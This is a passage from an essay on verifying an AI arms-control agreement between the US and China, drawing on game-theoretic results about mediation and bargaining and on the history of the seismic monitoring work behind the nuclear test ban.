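0.42 × 0.64 + 0.58 × 0.40 = 0.50

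from fighting, which is no better than accepting. If it knew that the rival was weak it would fight. The mediator prevents this by keeping what the weak state said confidential. A weak state has no reason to claim strength either, because it might end up in a war that it would probably lose.

With a mediator, the chance of war is 14%. In simple direct talks, where the opponent hears each honest admission of weakness, the lowest chance the two sides could achieve is 21%. Hörner and colleagues prove that an arbitrator who could impose a settlement would do no better than the mediator.

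In AI talks, a strong state would be one whose secret test results suggest it would do well without an agreement. It could tell the mediator that it is strong without showing its rival how well its models work or where it is behind. The mediator would then propose inspection terms that didn't reveal exactly what either side said.

But the mediator must be willing to let the talks fail. In the example, it ends them more than half the time when both states claim to be strong. In AI talks, those states would be two governments that each expect to win a race, and outsiders would badly want them to keep negotiating. Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator that can't commit to leaving may do no better than direct talks. They also assume that the mediator is unbiased and has no information of its own.

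Mediation helps in their model because a state's strength also affects what its opponent can expect from a war. Fey and Ramsay found that mediation had no advantage when each state's secret was its own cost of fighting. A test result that shows what covert AI can do resembles strength, since the AI could be used against the rival. The political embarrassment of letting inspectors in is more like a private cost, and a mediator may be no better than the two sides at getting an honest account of it.

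Finding a suitable mediator would also be hard. Hörner and colleagues cite figures showing that mediators took part in 46% of international crises between 1990 and 2001, and that less than a third of those mediators were individual states. A US–China mediator would have to be independent of both countries and able to keep their most valuable technical secrets from some of the world's best intelligence services.

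### Some good agreements are out of reach

Even the ideal arbitrator in that example can't prevent every war. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related result about trade in 1983. In their setting, a buyer and a seller each privately know what an object is worth to them, and neither is sure beforehand that a sale would benefit both. They showed that no set of rules can guarantee a sale whenever it would benefit both if the rules must also make each side willing to take part, give neither a reason to lie, and require no outside money.

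Suppose a state is buying access to its rival's data centres, perhaps with tariff cuts. The access is worth between 0 and 1 to the buyer and costs the seller between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A deal would benefit both half the time. Under the best rules that meet those conditions, they make a deal only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 0.25, which happens 28% of the time. They miss only the least valuable deals, so they still get 84% of the possible gain. An outsider could subsidise the negotiations so that no beneficial deal is missed, but the subsidy would have to average about 0.17 per negotiation, which is as large as the entire possible gain.

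This bargain is much simpler than an AI treaty, in which both states would buy and sell access and one side's secret might change what the other wanted. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a clever enough procedure will get every worthwhile treaty signed. Some talks will fail because each side held out for better terms, even though neither cheated and both would have preferred some deal to none.

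The theorem doesn't apply if both sides already know that a deal is worthwhile. If the access is worth at least 0.6 to the buyer and costs the seller at most 0.4, they can agree on a price of 0.5 without revealing anything. Evidence of a large, shared danger could therefore make an agreement easier to reach, even if both governments kept their exact beliefs secret.

### How seismologists prepared for a test ban

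Scientists took twenty years to assemble evidence of this kind for nuclear testing, starting more than a decade after the talks of 1958–63 failed to produce a complete ban. Console (2025), an Italian seismologist who took part, writes in *The GSE Story* that two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, left an expert meeting in July 1973 convinced that occasional meetings would achieve nothing concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate and a consistent agenda.

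The Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976 to specify a worldwide monitoring system, including the stations, the links between them and the centres that would analyse the data. American experts attended the first session that August, and Soviet experts had joined by the fourth a year later. At that session the members agreed on first drafts of all the remaining chapters of their final report, according to Basham (1977), a Canadian participant whose report on the meeting was confidential at the time.

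Members agreed early on to share two levels of data. Every station would routinely send a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time, frequency and amplitude. It would send the much larger full recording only when somebody asked about a particular event. In the early trials, analysts read the routine measurements off the seismograms by eye and sent them by telex over the world's weather network.

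Three worldwide tests followed. In 1984 the members exchanged the brief measurements. In 1991 they added full recordings, which went to experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. More than 50 countries took part in the third test, which ran from January 1995 to February 2000. A prototype centre in Arlington listed 99,212 events during that test, and its software then went to the treaty organization's centre in Vienna.

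The network's members practised mainly on natural earthquakes, so they all learned what it could detect without having to disclose a weapon or accuse another country of hiding one. AI powers could similarly practise on published models and dummy training runs before anyone asked to see secret ones.

The group's research was unconnected to political negotiations, and such groups have no mandate to negotiate treaties, according to *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a paper by VERTIC, a London organization that studies verification. Dahlman, who became the group's chairman, concluded that scientists can do the preparatory work before governments have committed to negotiating. Formal talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened in 1994, according to the CTBTO, the treaty's organization, after the scientists had been at work for 18 years.

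The experts' work was easier because their subject changed more slowly than AI does. Earthquakes in 1996 were much like earthquakes in 1976, but a test of what an AI model can do may be out of date within months. Daley therefore wants a counterpart for AI to work in short cycles, perhaps starting with separate national or unofficial exercises. He also points out that the seismologists worked within an established arms control system.

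### Expert panels and shared terms

Daley's proposed panel would consist of people with security clearances, or people both sides trust. It would test candidate monitoring systems to see what they detect, what secrets they leak and how quickly they give warning. The parties would agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test for, and the panel would publish its conclusions and their margins of error but keep sensitive methods secret. This would make it harder for an opponent of the treaty to invent a new way of evading it whenever agreement came close. The panel wouldn't need to know any government's p, because it would assess only how well the monitoring worked.

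Finke considers giving a council a more ambitious task. It might estimate the chance that unrestricted AI development would cause catastrophic harm over the next 25 years, and relax the limits once it thought unrestricted development was safe. This is much closer to the question governments disagree about, and he recognizes that they might reject the answer. They could weigh mass unemployment differently against the danger of rogue AI, or be more or less cautious than the council, and they would resent having it decide for them. He also considers narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a published list of mathematical problems about safe AI. Governments could agree on those more easily, but one could accept every solution and still think a covert lead would be decisive.

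*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019, and that each side has published three reports on AI terminology. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre involved, says that many experts on both sides have similar concerns about where AI is heading, and she wants the two countries to discuss AI evaluation and safety testing. Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggests a common system for classifying and assessing risks.

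Shared definitions would prevent some honest misunderstandings. If "unlikely" always meant a probability below 5%, a delegation that privately estimated 10% couldn't truthfully use the word. But shared definitions wouldn't make anyone more honest. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the speaker's motive to mislead limits how many messages are credible, however many terms the parties define.

### What shared evidence leaves open

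Joint tests could make some lies harder to maintain. Suppose a government states a p of 0.05, and both sides agree before a test that an alarming result is ten times as likely if a covert lead would be decisive as it is if the lead would not be. If the result is alarming, the government's stated p should rise to 0.34 by Bayes's rule. It can keep saying 0.05 only by rejecting what it agreed about the test or by admitting that its earlier figure was wrong.

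If the government's real p was 0.5 before the test, it is now 0.91. The government can still say 0.34 without contradicting itself, and the gap between what it says and what it believes has grown from 0.45 to 0.57. But it now gains less by lying. Before the test, it could negotiate a detection probability of 0.37 when deterring it took 0.83. Now it can negotiate 0.78 when deterring it takes 0.90. Its expected gain from lying and cheating has fallen from about 28 to 12, even though the test hasn't revealed what it believes.

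A government could hide its misreporting by influencing which test is used. If it has already run a similar test in secret, it knows roughly what to expect and can argue for a different test or insist that an alarming result wouldn't mean much. Disclosed funding and independent replication, which Daley recommends, would expose some rigged tests but wouldn't stop a government from vetoing a good one.

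Shared measurements also leave each government to judge how much risk it will accept, as in the earlier test ban talks. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, after two decades of joint seismology. Corden lists the concerns raised in the proceedings: whether American weapons would stay reliable without testing, whether anyone could verify the treaty effectively, what harm undetected cheating might do, and whether the treaty was good for national security. Seismologists could help with the verification question by estimating the smallest explosion a network could detect, but senators still had to judge how much a smaller one would matter. The Clinton administration ordered a review, and the National Academy of Sciences published a study of the technical issues in 2002. George W. Bush's administration didn't ask the Senate to reconsider. According to Baker,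 the monitoring network now has about 300 stations and no known major failures, but in 2023 he judged that the treaty was not on track to enter into force.
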